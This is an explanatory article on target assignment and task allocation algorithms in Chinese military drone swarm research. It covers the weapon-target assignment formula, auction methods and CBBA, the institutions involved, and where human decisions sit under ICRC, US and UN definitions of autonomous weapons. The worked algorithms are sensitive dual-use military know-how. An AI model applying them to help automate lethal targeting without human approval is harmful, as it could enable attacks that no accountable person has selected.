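# Task allocation and target assignment algorithms in Chinese drone swarm research

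## The target assignment problem and the Chinese research on it

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that exchange information and coordinate their movements, so that a small crew can direct the group without piloting each aircraft. There is no agreed number of drones at which an ordinary formation becomes a swarm. Task allocation is the process of deciding which drones search an area, confirm a sighting, attack, and check the result afterwards, and in what order. Target assignment is the part of task allocation that covers which drone attacks which target. Drones mapping a forest fire, for example, need task allocation but no target assignment. A raid on a fixed list of sites may need little task allocation beyond target assignment.

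Chinese universities and military institutes publish a great deal on both task allocation and target assignment. *Research review of UAV swarm mission planning method* (Jia and Wang, 2021) describes mission planning for unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs, or drones) as the top level of swarm planning, which maps drones to tasks and keeps them cooperating. *Review on UAV swarm task allocation technology* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls task allocation a key technology for swarms to carry out combat missions efficiently. Target assignment matters outside engineering because its output is a decision about what to attack. A person can make that decision before launch, or a program can make it in flight from sensor data.

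### The weapon-target assignment problem

Many of the algorithms solve some version of one problem from Cold War operations research. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Current development and future prospects of multi-target assignment problem*, trace it to a 1958 study by Manne, who asked how a defender should divide interceptors among incoming ballistic missiles. Later researchers carried the model over to other kinds of combat, and Liu and colleagues note that it serves an attacker as well as a defender. Its standard form, which Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, write for launchers and which works equally well for drones, is:

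minimise Σ_j V_j × Π_i (1 − p_ij)^x_ij

with Σ_j x_ij = 1 for every drone i, and every x_ij equal to 0 or 1.

Here i indexes the drones and j indexes the targets. V_j is the target value, a measure of how much target j is worth attacking. The probability that drone i destroys target j, if it attacks it, is p_ij, so 1 − p_ij is the probability that the target survives that drone. The decision variable x_ij equals 1 if drone i goes to target j and 0 if it does not. Because x_ij is an exponent and any positive number to the power 0 is 1, drones that go elsewhere do not affect the product. The symbol Π multiplies over all drones and gives the probability that target j survives everything sent against it, assuming the drones succeed or fail independently. The symbol Σ in the first line adds over the targets to give the expected surviving target value, which the best assignment minimizes. The condition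 below the formula assigns each drone to exactly one target, which suits a drone that can attack only once.

A simple example has three drones and two targets, the first worth 10 and the second worth 6. Every drone has a success probability of 0.5 against either target, so each drone that attacks a target halves that target's expected value.

| Drones on the first target (value 10) | Drones on the second target (value 6) | Expected surviving value |
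|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.25 + 6 = 7.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 + 3 = 5.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 + 0.75 = 10.75 |

The best division is two drones on the first target and one on the second. Assigning each drone in turn to the target where it removes the most value gives the same division without the table. The first drone removes 5 from the first target, and the next removes 3 from the second. The last removes 2.5 from the first target, whereas it would remove 1.5 from the second. Operations researchers call these amounts marginal returns.

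The answer depends heavily on the target values. If the second target were worth 11 instead of 6, the best division would change to one drone for the first target and two for the second. If it were worth less than 2.5, no drone would go there. The target values V_j, the success probabilities and the list of targets are all inputs that the formula does not determine. In the air-defence setting that Pytlak and colleagues consider, threat assessment and target selection come before the assignment. Software may do much of that work too, such as classifying an aircraft and inferring its intent from its track.

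Researchers change the base problem in several ways. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, sort weapons into types, allow the planner to leave some unused, and mention upper and lower limits on the number of weapons per target. Allowing unused weapons changes little by itself, since any extra weapon with some chance of success lowers the total surviving value. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, minimise the surviving value plus a cost for each weapon used, which does change the answer. With a cost of 2.75 per drone, the third drone in the example would go unused, because it lowers the surviving value by only 2.5.

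### Why large cases are hard

Three drones and two targets give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible assignments, few enough for a person to check. Twenty drones and 20 targets give 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶. But a large number of possible assignments does not by itself make the problem hard. Ahuja and colleagues note that exact methods have existed since 1958 for the case where all weapons are identical. For identical drones, the rule of marginal returns always gives the best assignment.

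The rule can fail when the drones differ. Take two targets worth 64 each and five drones. Two strong drones each succeed with probability 7/8, cutting a target's expected value to an eighth, and three weaker ones each succeed with probability 3/4, cutting it to a quarter. The rule places one strong drone on each target, then one weak drone on each, then the last weak drone on either. That leaves 0.5 on one target and 2 on the other, for a total of 2.5. Putting both strong drones on one target and all three weak ones on the other leaves 1 on each, for a total of 2. The rule misses this better division because it never moves a drone it has already placed. Swapping the strong drone in the team of three with the weak drone in the team of two after the rule finishes would produce the better division.

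Ahuja and colleagues credit Lloyd and Witsenhausen with proving in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete. The version that asks for the best assignment is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. The online note *Weapon-target assignment problem* gives a short proof that the problem is NP-hard. It uses two targets of equal value and weapons that each divide a target's expected value by some whole number, as the drones above divide it by 8 or by 4. Two additional weapons have probabilities chosen so that the total expected value reaches its minimum only if the divisors of the other weapons sent at the first target multiply to a particular product. An algorithm that always found the best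 assignment quickly could therefore also quickly decide whether some of the numbers on a list multiply to a given product, which is known to be an NP-complete problem.

This is a statement about the worst case, and in practice algorithms can now solve much larger problems than they once could. In 2003 Ahuja and colleagues wrote that no exact method could solve even 20 weapons against 20 targets; their own algorithms solved cases of up to 80 against 80 and came close to the best answer for 200 against 200 within a few seconds. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, handle 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. Their program chooses a team of weapons for each target rather than a target for each weapon. The number of possible teams is enormous, so the program starts with a few and adds another only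 when a separate calculation shows that it could lower the total.

Bi and colleagues name computational complexity as a weakness of exact methods. This is now much less of a problem for the static base problem, but it remains more of one for the problems that swarm researchers tend to pose. Those add flight paths, time windows, tasks that must follow one another and drones that fail, and a small onboard computer may have to find an answer within seconds. Bi and colleagues list several open problems, including how to find a good new allocation in limited time after an unexpected event, and how to allocate tasks in large mixed swarms when the choice of task and the choice of route depend on each other.

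### Stages, changes in flight and the place of the computation

Static assignment divides all the drones among the targets at once, with every drone and target known at the start. Dynamic assignment works in stages. Some drones attack, a sensor or an observer assesses the damage, and the next stage divides the remaining drones among the targets still standing. Pytlak and colleagues call this pattern shoot-look-shoot.

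Even in the small example, checking the results of the first attacks before assigning the last drone lowers the expected surviving value. Suppose one drone attacks each target and the third waits. The four possible outcomes are equally likely. If both targets fall, nothing survives. If only the first stands, the third drone attacks it and leaves an expected value of 5; if only the second stands, it leaves 3. If both stand, the third drone attacks the first and leaves 5 + 6 = 11. The average is 4.75, compared with 5.5 for the best static division of the same three drones. This assumes that there is time to check and that the damage assessment is right.

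Finding the best policy takes a much larger calculation, because a planner has to consider every combination of targets that might still stand at each stage. With N targets, there are 2^N combinations. Pytlak and colleagues found no published computational results for this full approach at practical sizes such as 100 targets and 200 weapons. Their method is a form of receding-horizon control, in which a planner looks some way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again with fresh information.

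Bi and colleagues use another pair of terms, pre-assignment and reassignment, which recur throughout the Chinese literature. Pre-assignment divides known targets among the drones before or at the start of a mission. Reassignment divides targets again during the mission, after a loss, a failure or the discovery of a new target. Suppose the swarm in the example sets out with two drones for the first target and one for the second, and the single drone fails on the way. If the other two keep to the plan, the expected surviving value is 2.5 + 6 = 8.5. If one of them switches to the second target, it is 5 + 3 = 8. Reassignment here moves a drone to a target that was on the list but not assigned to it at launch. A target found in flight must be added to the list and given a value before any formula can send a drone to it.

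The two pairs of terms overlap but are not equivalent. A reassignment can be a static calculation that the swarm runs again with fewer drones, or it can revise only part of the existing plan. In *Autonomous Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms*, Jiang, Ma and Xue (2025) first compute a pre-assignment for a swarm without faults. When a drone fails, their method determines how the healthy drones can move, limits how much of the plan can change and builds the new assignment from the old one. They tested it in simulation.

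The computation can be central or distributed. In a central design, one computer on the ground, in a crewed aircraft or in a leading drone collects the data, solves the problem and sends out the result. In a distributed design, each drone computes part of the answer and resolves conflicts with its neighbours by radio. A central computer can work with the whole picture, but Mammadov and colleagues point out that losing it stops the system and that its links become a bottleneck, since every drone has to send in what it sees. Distributed designs avoid this dependence, but the drones work with partial information and have to reach agreement, and their radio traffic can reveal their positions. The choice of design does not determine which decisions a person makes. In the distributed algorithm that Mammadov and colleagues propose, no drone knows the others' weapons or even how many other drones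 there are, but all of them share an identifier and a value for each target, and the algorithm takes those values as given.

### Institutions and journals

China leads this research by at least one measure. In 2024, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) rated 24 of the 64 technologies it tracks, including drones, swarming and collaborative robots, as having a high risk of a Chinese monopoly in high-impact research. The rating is based on published research and the number of leading institutions, not on working swarms.

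Five institutions appear repeatedly in this research. The National University of Defense Technology in Changsha and the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an belong to the People's Liberation Army. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, Beihang University in Beijing and the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics are civilian universities with long-standing ties to the defence industry, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees all three. Military and civilian researchers also work together. Liu and colleagues, for instance, come from the National University of Defense Technology and Northwestern Polytechnical. Bi's group, at Northwestern Polytechnical's school of aeronautics, wrote its review with a co-author from Shandong Jiaotong University and had grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, the Aeronautical Science Foundation and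 a fund for central universities.

The Chinese reviews by Jia and Wang and by Bi and colleagues both appeared in *Systems Engineering and Electronics*. The journal's sponsors are the defence technology academy of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, and two learned societies, one for astronautics and one for systems engineering. Judging by the reviews' reference lists, many other papers appear in general engineering journals such as *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*, *Control and Decision*, *Acta Automatica Sinica* and *Control Theory & Applications*, and some appear in *Acta Armamentarii* and *Fire Control & Command Control*, which have a more clearly military readership. Chinese groups also publish in English, in the *Chinese Journal of Aeronautics*, in the China Ordnance Society's *Defence Technology* and in foreign journals.

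The same lists mix military and civilian applications. Bi and colleagues cite work on using drones against radars and suppressing enemy air defences, but also on last-mile parcel delivery and disaster relief. A method built for one application can often serve another with different inputs, so the title of an algorithm paper is a poor guide to how the method will be used.

Research on target assignment has grown quickly. Liu and colleagues collected 463 papers from all countries, using Scopus data up to May 2023. They found no more than five papers a year until 2004 and no more than 25 a year until 2015, after which the number kept rising. They also found the keyword "optimization" throughout the period and concluded that most researchers treat target assignment as an optimisation problem.

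### How Bi and colleagues classify the methods

The review by Bi and colleagues classifies the algorithms first by whether a control centre or the drones do the computing, and then by solution method.

| Class | How it works | Strengths and weaknesses in the review | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central: optimisation | Builds an exact mathematical model and solves it | Complex, with a heavy load on the control centre; poor at expressing chance and change | Exhaustive search, graph theory, dynamic programming, branch and bound |
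| Central: heuristic | Improves trial solutions, trading quality against computing time | Easy to implement and fast; results vary from run to run, and it depends on a fixed control centre | Genetic algorithms, particle-swarm optimisation |
| Distributed: top-down | Breaks the problem into simpler sub-problems, which the drones settle by negotiation | Easy to understand and to scale up; needs good communications | Market-based methods, distributed Markov decision methods, distributed constraint optimisation |
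| Distributed: bottom-up | Gives each drone rules for reacting to what it senses, so that a division of labour emerges | Simple to compute, robust and little affected by swarm size | Swarm-intelligence self-organisation, threshold response, ant-colony optimisation |

The market-based methods include auctions, in which drones bid for tasks, and contract-net bidding, in which one drone announces a task and awards it to another. Three years earlier, Jia and Wang had made a similar distinction between top-down planning, which uses logic and rules, and bottom-up planning, in which order emerges from simple individual behaviour.

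The categories are less distinct than they appear in the table. Ant-colony optimisation is in the bottom-up row because it is modelled on insects that follow local cues, but a single computer can run it as an ordinary search over trial solutions, much like a genetic algorithm. The table has no row for coalition games, in which drones join and leave groups around tasks, although the review cites several. It also has no row for learned policies. Bi and colleagues submitted their manuscript in May 2022, and two years later Liu and colleagues counted machine learning as one of three main families of algorithms, alongside exact and heuristic methods.

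The classification also has no column for human involvement. A "control centre" in the table is where the computation happens, which could mean an officer who uses planning software and checks every pairing, or an unattended computer that sends its result straight to the drones.

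## Six decisions inside a target assignment, and who can make them

Target assignment usually combines human and automatic decisions. An officer may choose the targets and leave software to pair them with drones, or software may find the targets and propose pairings that an officer has to confirm. One swarm can therefore rely on human input for some decisions and onboard optimisation for others.

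Armed forces already divide this work into steps. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes NATO's process. Staff collect candidate targets, check the intelligence behind them, ask whether each is a lawful military objective, rank those that pass and approve some for attack. Just before the attack, the attacking unit must confirm that the object it sees is the one on the list. Sari concludes that target selection is a process rather than a single choice, and that a machine could in principle take over any of the steps.

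### The six decision points

For a swarm that uses an assignment algorithm, the process comes down to six decision points.

| Decision point | Question | A person settles it | A program settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target list | Which objects may the swarm attack? | An officer marks each object on a map | Software adds any object that matches a stored profile |
| Target values | How much is each target worth attacking? | An officer enters 10 and 6 | Software computes values from type, distance and apparent threat |
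| Objective and constraints | What should the assignment achieve, and within what limits? | A planner chooses the formula and allows at most two drones per target | Software changes the objective when drones run short |
| Pairing | Which drone attacks which target? | An officer matches them by hand | An algorithm computes the match |
| Approval | May this attack go ahead? | An officer confirms each pairing | The drones attack once the pairing is complete |
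| Changes in flight | Who may alter any of the other five after launch? | An officer radios a new list | The swarm revises its own list or pairings |

An officer who describes a class of target, such as radars of a certain type, sets the criteria for the target list, but which targets end up on it depends on what the sensors find and how the software classifies it. Approval means permission to attack particular targets that the approver knows about, so an order to launch counts as approval only for targets already on the list.

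It also matters which person makes each decision. An engineer may have written a table of target values years before the mission, and the officer who launches the swarm may never have seen it. In that case a human chose the values, but not one who is responsible for the attack.

Even if every point had only two possible answers, a person or a program, there would be 2⁶ = 64 combinations.

### How much the values decide

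In the earlier example of three drones and two targets, a person can steer the assignment without pairing any drone with a target. If the first target is still worth 10 and every success probability is 0.5, the best division of the drones depends only on the value of the second target.

| Value of the second target | Drones on the first target | Drones on the second target |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | 3 | 0 |
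| Between 2.5 and 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Between 10 and 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Above 40 | 0 | 3 |

The lowest threshold comes from comparing two uses of the last drone. Sending it to the first target as a third drone lowers the expected surviving value by 1.25, while sending it alone to the second target lowers it by half of that target's value. The two uses are equally good if the second target is worth 2.5, and the first target is the better choice if the second is worth less. Only the ratio of the values matters, so targets worth 100 and 25 would give the same tie.

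An officer who enters 10 and 2 has in effect decided that no drone will attack the second target, although it is still on the list. But software can change the result before the pairing starts. Suppose the officer gives the second target a value of 4, and the software multiplies each value by its confidence that it has classified the object correctly. If it is certain about the first target and has a confidence of 0.7 in the second, the second target's working value is 2.8 and one drone goes there. With a confidence of 0.6, the working value is 2.4 and no drone goes there. Success probabilities can also change the result. If the second target is worth 6 but a drone has only a 0.2 chance against it, the first drone sent there would remove 1.2, and all three drones go to the first target.

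The objective and constraints can override the target values. If every listed target must receive at least one drone, the second target gets one even if its value is close to zero. If the objective is instead to maximize the chance of destroying both targets, the values do not affect the calculation. Sending two drones to one target and one to the other gives a probability of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, whichever target gets two, while sending all three to one target gives zero.

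An officer can work all this out in advance for two targets, but it is much harder for forty, because whether a target gets a drone depends on the values of all the others.

### Location, authority and the power to stop

Like "control centre", the words "onboard" and "distributed" in algorithm papers leave open who authorised the attack and whether anyone can stop it.

Drones can run an auction among themselves and then wait for an officer to confirm the result. They can also fly in radio silence against targets that an officer picked before launch, but then the officer who authorised the attack can no longer call it off.

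To stop an attack, a person needs a working radio link, information that arrives early enough to act on, and drones programmed to obey a cancellation even after they have settled which drone attacks which target. Even with all three, the person may only be able to cancel the whole attack, not take one target off the list. Someone also has to choose beforehand what the drones do if the link fails, such as continue the attack or turn back.

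### In, on and out of the loop

Three common labels describe a person's place in the attack.

- With a human in the loop (人在回路中, *rén zài huílù zhōng*), the system waits for a person's approval before it attacks.
- With a human on the loop (人在回路上, *rén zài huílù shàng*), the system goes ahead unless a person steps in.
- With the human out of the loop (人在回路外, *rén zài huílù wài*), nobody approves or vetoes an attack after activation.

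If the officer never responds, a swarm with a human in the loop does not attack, but one with a human on the loop does. Some Chinese authors write 环 (*huán*, "ring") instead of 回路 (*huílù*, "loop"). The short form 人在回路 ("human in the loop") is ambiguous because engineers also use it for simulations with a live operator at the controls.

Labels such as "in the loop" and "out of the loop" cover who approves an attack and who can make some changes in flight, but not who chooses the target list or sets the target values. A person may have chosen every target before launch and then be out of the loop, or may be in the loop but confirming attacks on targets that software found, valued and assigned to drones.

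### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In a widely used definition based on target selection, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2022) describes autonomous weapon systems as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A person activates the weapon, and it strikes when sensor data match a general description of a target, known as a target profile. As the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* explains, the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

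The US Department of Defense has a similar definition. It also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement on autonomous weapons, shows that the same missile is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a particular tank and fires, but autonomous if the operator sends it to circle over an area and find a tank.

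In September 2026 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, it covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, and without intervention by a human operator. The ICRC had called a draft of the description "workable and principled" in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The description is not law. The November talks ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty and will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026). China has proposed its own, narrower category of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons.

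The UN text makes an exception where the people planning or carrying out an attack determine the specific target or a "specific group of targets". The chair explains in a UN transcript that these people must have determined the group themselves, for example a particular formation they have identified. A class of targets within which the system finds its own targets does not qualify.

### Hard cases

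Suppose an officer lists six particular targets and the swarm pairs them with drones. This is probably not an autonomous weapon under any of the three definitions, because a person selected everything the swarm may attack. That holds even if the pairing is fully automatic and computed onboard. The classification is less clear if there are only four drones. The software then leaves out at least two targets, so it selects in the everyday sense of choosing between alternatives, although it cannot add a target the officer did not choose.

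The answer also depends on what the officer listed. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), several states wanted the exception to read "group of specific targets". Bangladesh argued that "specific group of targets" could let a system pick individual targets within a broader category. The chair deliberately kept "specific group of targets", because the other wording would treat each member of the group as an individual target. An officer who marks a column of vehicles may therefore fall under the exception without having looked at every vehicle. Ireland also pointed out that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels. The chair then proposed adding a reference to the moment of engagement, to address weapons that lie dormant long after someone has set their targets.

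A swarm is most clearly an autonomous weapon when an officer marks an area and a class of target. The officer does not know which objects the swarm will attack, and all three definitions cover this case. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier document from the same UN expert group, states that a system can still fall under the definition if a person sets the target parameters. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of Sari's argument, gives the Israeli Harpy as an existing example. Its users can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library and attacks a match. People have decided that hostile radars are lawful targets, built the library and set how close a match must be, but the weapon selects the particular radar to attack.

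Lawyers disagree about whether those earlier decisions are enough. The ICRC wants users to satisfy themselves, when they activate the system, that every possible strike will be lawful, and it proposes strict limits on target types, area and duration to make that realistic. Sari replies that the duty to verify a target concerns the actual object, and knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not show that the object a sensor has detected is a launcher. In his view, part of the checking has to happen after launch, and the system must do it, hand it back to a person or break off the attack.

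An officer who has ten seconds to approve forty pairings has a quarter of a second for each. Formally there is a human in the loop, and the software looks more like a decision-support system than an autonomous weapon, which the ICRC treats as separate categories. But the definitions set no minimum time or level of attention for "human intervention". Sari warns that automation can reduce an operator's decision to confirmation, and Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* suggests that autonomous systems may need to run at human speed. If the officer studied the same forty targets an hour earlier, ten seconds may be enough to glance at the pairings. If software has just found the targets, it is hardly enough to read the list. The officer is on the loop rather than in it if silence after ten seconds counts as consent.

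Where the computer is located matters much less. If a ground computer assigns the targets and the drones only obey, no single drone selects anything, so a definition that covered only the aircraft would miss the case. Sari notes that military doctrine usually counts control equipment and communication links as part of a weapon system if the weapon needs them to work. The UN wording, which refers to components "operating together", supports the same reading, and Mexico stressed that the parts need not be physically joined. If the ground computer finds the targets and sends out attack orders that nobody reviews, the computer and drones together look like an autonomous weapon. If an officer listed the targets, this is the same as the case of the six listed targets. How far such a system extends remains unclear. An earlier draft used the phrase "functionally integrated" components. The chair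 said that the new wording means the same, but Sari doubts it, because sensors and analysis software that only feed data to a weapon might now count as parts of it.

A pop-up target can move a swarm from one category to another during a flight. A drone may find a new object while the swarm is flying to its listed targets. If the drone reports the object and an officer adds it to the list, a person has still selected every target. NATO procedures have a faster track for such finds, with the same kinds of checks in compressed form. If the software adds the object itself and the swarm attacks it, the swarm has selected a target in the ICRC's sense, even if an officer chose all the others. The UN wording could cover that swarm even before it finds anything, because it applies to what a system is capable of doing.

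Adding a target also changes the rest of the assignment. If a third target worth 8 is added to the example with targets worth 10 and 6, the best division becomes one drone per target, and the first target loses one of its two attackers even though its value hasn't changed. An officer who approves the new target may not realise that this changes the attack on an old one. Permission to reassign drones in flight therefore has to specify whether it covers new targets or only those already listed, and whether the officer sees the revised pairings before the drones act on them.

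## Auctions among drones

In an auction, drones decide among themselves which drone takes which task. Each drone bids according to its scores, which measure how much the swarm gains if that drone does a given task. A score may combine a target's value with the drone's distance from it, its remaining fuel or its chance of success. Someone or something has to supply the tasks and scores before the drones can bid. The usual starting points are Dimitri Bertsekas's price auction and the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA).

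### Bertsekas's price auction

Bertsekas, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first proposed his auction algorithm in 1979. It solves the assignment problem, which is to match n drones one to one with n tasks to maximize the total score. This is easier than the weapon-target assignment problem because the score of a pair does not depend on the other drones' assignments. The two problems are the same if each target may receive at most one drone, in which case the score of a pair is V_j × p_ij, the value that the drone can expect to remove.

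In *Auction Algorithms*, Bertsekas gives every task a price. A drone's net value for a task is its score minus the price. In a simple version where no drone has a task at the start, a drone without a task bids as follows:

1. It picks the task with the highest net value.
2. It raises that task's price by the bid increment, which is its best net value minus its second-best net value, plus a small constant ε (epsilon).
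3. It takes the task, and any drone that held the task before has to bid again.

The auction ends when every drone has a task. Suppose drone A scores 10 on task 1 and 8 on task 2, while drone B scores 9 and 3. Giving task 1 to A and task 2 to B yields 10 + 3 = 13, and the reverse yields 8 + 9 = 17. With ε = 0.25 and both prices starting at zero, the auction takes three bids.

| Bidder | Net value of task 1 | Net value of task 2 | Bid increment | Result |
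|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 2 + 0.25 = 2.25 | A takes task 1 at a price of 2.25 |
| B | 6.75 | 3 | 3.75 + 0.25 = 4 | B takes task 1 at a price of 6.25 |
| A | 3.75 | 8 | 4.25 + 0.25 = 4.5 | A takes task 2 at a price of 4.5 |

The auction assigns task 2 to drone A and task 1 to drone B, for a total score of 17, the highest possible. A scores higher than B on task 1, but A loses only 2 points by switching to task 2, whereas B would lose 6. The bid increments depend on these differences, so B can raise the price of task 1 until A prefers task 2.

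The constant ε prevents a deadlock. Suppose three drones each score 5 on two of the tasks and 0 on the third. Without ε, a drone that finds two tasks equally attractive adds nothing to the price, and the drones can keep taking the same two tasks from one another forever. With ε = 0.25, every bid raises a price by at least 0.25, and after about twenty bids the prices of the two good tasks are high enough that one drone takes the third.

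A larger ε ends such contests sooner but can produce a worse assignment. When the auction stops, each drone's net value is within ε of the best it could get at the final prices. Switching to any other complete assignment would therefore raise the combined net value of all n drones by at most n × ε. Both assignments use every task exactly once, so their total prices are equal, and the auction's total score is within n × ε of the best possible. If all scores are whole numbers and ε is less than 1/n, the error is less than 1 and must be zero.

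For two drones, any ε below 0.5 guarantees the best total. With ε = 5, A's opening bid would raise the price of task 1 to 7. B would then have a net value of 2 for task 1 and 3 for task 2, so it would take task 2, and the auction would end with a total of 13.

For many problems, the number of bidding rounds grows in proportion to the largest score divided by ε. Bertsekas therefore recommends ε-scaling, which runs the auction with a large ε first, then with smaller ones, starting each time from the previous run's prices. His *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions* (2023) describes this as a way to resolve price wars, and distinguishes such "aggressive" bidding from a "cooperative" kind.

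An auction can also assign several drones to one target by dividing the target into slots, each valued at the marginal return of one more drone. Identical drones then fill the most valuable slots, which gives the best assignment. If some drones are stronger than others, a slot's value depends on which drones hold the other slots at that target, and the auction is no longer guaranteed to find the best assignment.

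### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

When a swarm has no shared record of bids, each drone has to keep its own and compare it with its neighbours' records. Choi, Brunet and How (2009) proposed two algorithms for this in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. One gives each drone a single task, and the other, the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), lets each drone take several.

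Under CBBA, each drone keeps a bundle (the tasks it currently claims) and a path (the order in which it plans to do them). It also records the highest bid it knows of for each task, the drone that made that bid, and the age of its information. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (Sao, Ho and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases that the drones repeat until no two claim the same task.

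In the bidding phase, a drone tries each unclaimed task at every position in its path and bids the largest increase in its total score that the task would bring. It adds the task with the largest bid to its bundle, provided the bid beats the highest one on record, and repeats this until the bundle is full.

In the exchange phase, neighbours compare records. For each task, a drone copies the neighbour's entry, clears its own if the information is unclear, or keeps its own if that is at least as recent. A drone outbid on a task drops it and every task it added later, because it calculated its bids for those later tasks assuming it would also do the lost one.

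CBBA gives a different result from the price auction when drones A and B can take only one task each. Both first bid for task 1, A with 10 and B with 9. When they compare records, B drops task 1 and takes task 2 for a score of 3, which brings the total to 13. A's bid of 10 does not show B that A could switch to task 2 and lose only 2 points. If each drone may take two tasks and the scores add up, A keeps both for a total of 18, and B does nothing. The one-task limit is realistic for drones that can attack only once.

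The result of 13 is about 76 percent of the best score, and CBBA guarantees at least 50 percent. With one task per drone, this guarantee holds because the algorithm in effect picks the highest remaining score again and again. Each pick displaces at most two pairs from the best assignment, one with the same drone and one with the same task, and neither can score higher than the pick itself. In the example, giving task 1 to A displaces pairs worth 8 and 9, both below 10. The result can be very close to half the best score. If A scored 10 and 9.9 while B scored 9.9 and 0, CBBA would end at 10 and the best total would be 19.8. In simulations, CBBA usually does much better, often reaching more than 90 percent of the best score.

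The guarantee requires that the drones have accurate information about the situation and that the scores show diminishing marginal gain, meaning that a task never becomes more valuable to a drone because the drone has taken on another. The standard proof that the drones will reach agreement assumes that they exchange records in step over a fixed network in which every drone can reach every other, directly or through relays. The number of rounds needed is then at most the number of tasks to assign times the network's diameter, which is the number of hops between the two drones furthest apart. For example, eight drones connected in a line have a diameter of 7, so they need at most 56 rounds to agree on eight tasks.

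Combat tasks can easily break the condition on marginal gain. An attack on an unconfirmed target may be worth nothing on its own but a lot once the swarm has also taken on confirming the target. Even when all the conditions hold, the 50 percent is relative to the best total possible under the scores the drones received, so if a target value is wrong, the assignment with the best total is wrong too.

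Guillet, Grand and colleagues extend CBBA so that one participant can bid on behalf of another, which permits anything from full decentralisation to full human control. In the example, a person could change the pairing without taking over the whole calculation by bidding 11 for task 1 in B's name. This would outbid A, send A to task 2 and bring the total to 17.

### Auction designs from Chinese institutions

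Chinese researchers have mostly changed how the drones share information and how the auction handles tasks that depend on one another. *Multi-UAV Task Assignment for Grouped Tasks* (2018), by Xu, Gong and colleagues at Shenyang Ligong University and Tianjin University, first presents an auction in which the drones use a central price list in a shared data store. It then removes the store by having each drone repeatedly adopt the highest value it receives from its neighbours. The model takes the tasks, their division into groups and the benefits as given.

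*A heterogeneous multi-task assignment algorithm based on multi-round distributed auction* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers tasks that must be done in order. Each target in the model needs detection, then attack, then damage assessment, and a drone may be capable of only some of these. The researchers work at Beihang University, an electronics institute in Nanjing and Unit 32806 of the People's Liberation Army.

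The method runs a separate auction for each kind of task. Within an auction, the drones use Bertsekas's increment and keep local tables of the highest bids and bidders. If two drones tie for the highest bid, the one with the higher index number wins. Between auctions, the drones agree on which targets are still available. A target enters the attack auction only if some drone has won the job of detecting it, and enters the assessment auction only if some drone has won the attack. The other targets become "virtual" targets, which score lower than every real one. The method also adds virtual targets when there are more drones than targets, because the surplus drones would otherwise bid forever.

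This avoids the problem of an attack that gains value from an earlier task, but only at the planning stage. The three auctions form one calculation that doesn't use what the detecting drones find, so a drone can win the task of attacking a target before any drone has confirmed that the target is there. To make the attack conditional on confirmation, the swarm would have to wait between auctions for a sensor result or a person's decision.

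Lyu and colleagues tested the method in simulation with eight drones, each of which could communicate only with its neighbours in a chain. The number of capable drones was the limiting factor in nearly every auction.

| | Ten targets | Six targets |
|---|---|---|
| Drones able to detect / targets given a detection task | 6 / 6 | 7 / 6 |
| Drones able to attack / targets given an attack task | 6 / 6 | 5 / 5 |
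| Drones able to assess / targets given an assessment task | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 |

With ten targets, four therefore received no drone, and three of the six under attack received no damage assessment. The choice of targets depended mainly on distance. Lyu and colleagues placed the drones and targets at random and calculated each score from the distance between them and a grade for the target's importance. The grade is an input that an officer, a database or a recognition program could supply. In the test with ten targets, all had the same grade, and the description of the test with six lists changes only to the number of targets and the drones' abilities. The experiments therefore give little evidence of how the method weighs importance against distance. The published formula is also unclear on this, because it raises a negative distance to a fractional power, which generally does not give a real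 number.

Chen, Hua and colleagues at Beihang (2024) tackle a different problem, in which a drone may hear only from its neighbours. In *Target Assignment in the Multi-UAV Combat Based on Distributed Compensation Auction Algorithm*, each drone first estimates the state of all the others from what its neighbours send. The team's fixed-time consensus protocol brings these estimates into line within a time limit that does not depend on how far apart they were at the start. The drones then hold the auction. In simulation, they completed the assignment using only their neighbours' information. The scores come from a benefit matrix, which has one number for each pairing of a drone and a target. The researchers model this matrix and the set of targets together before the auction begins.

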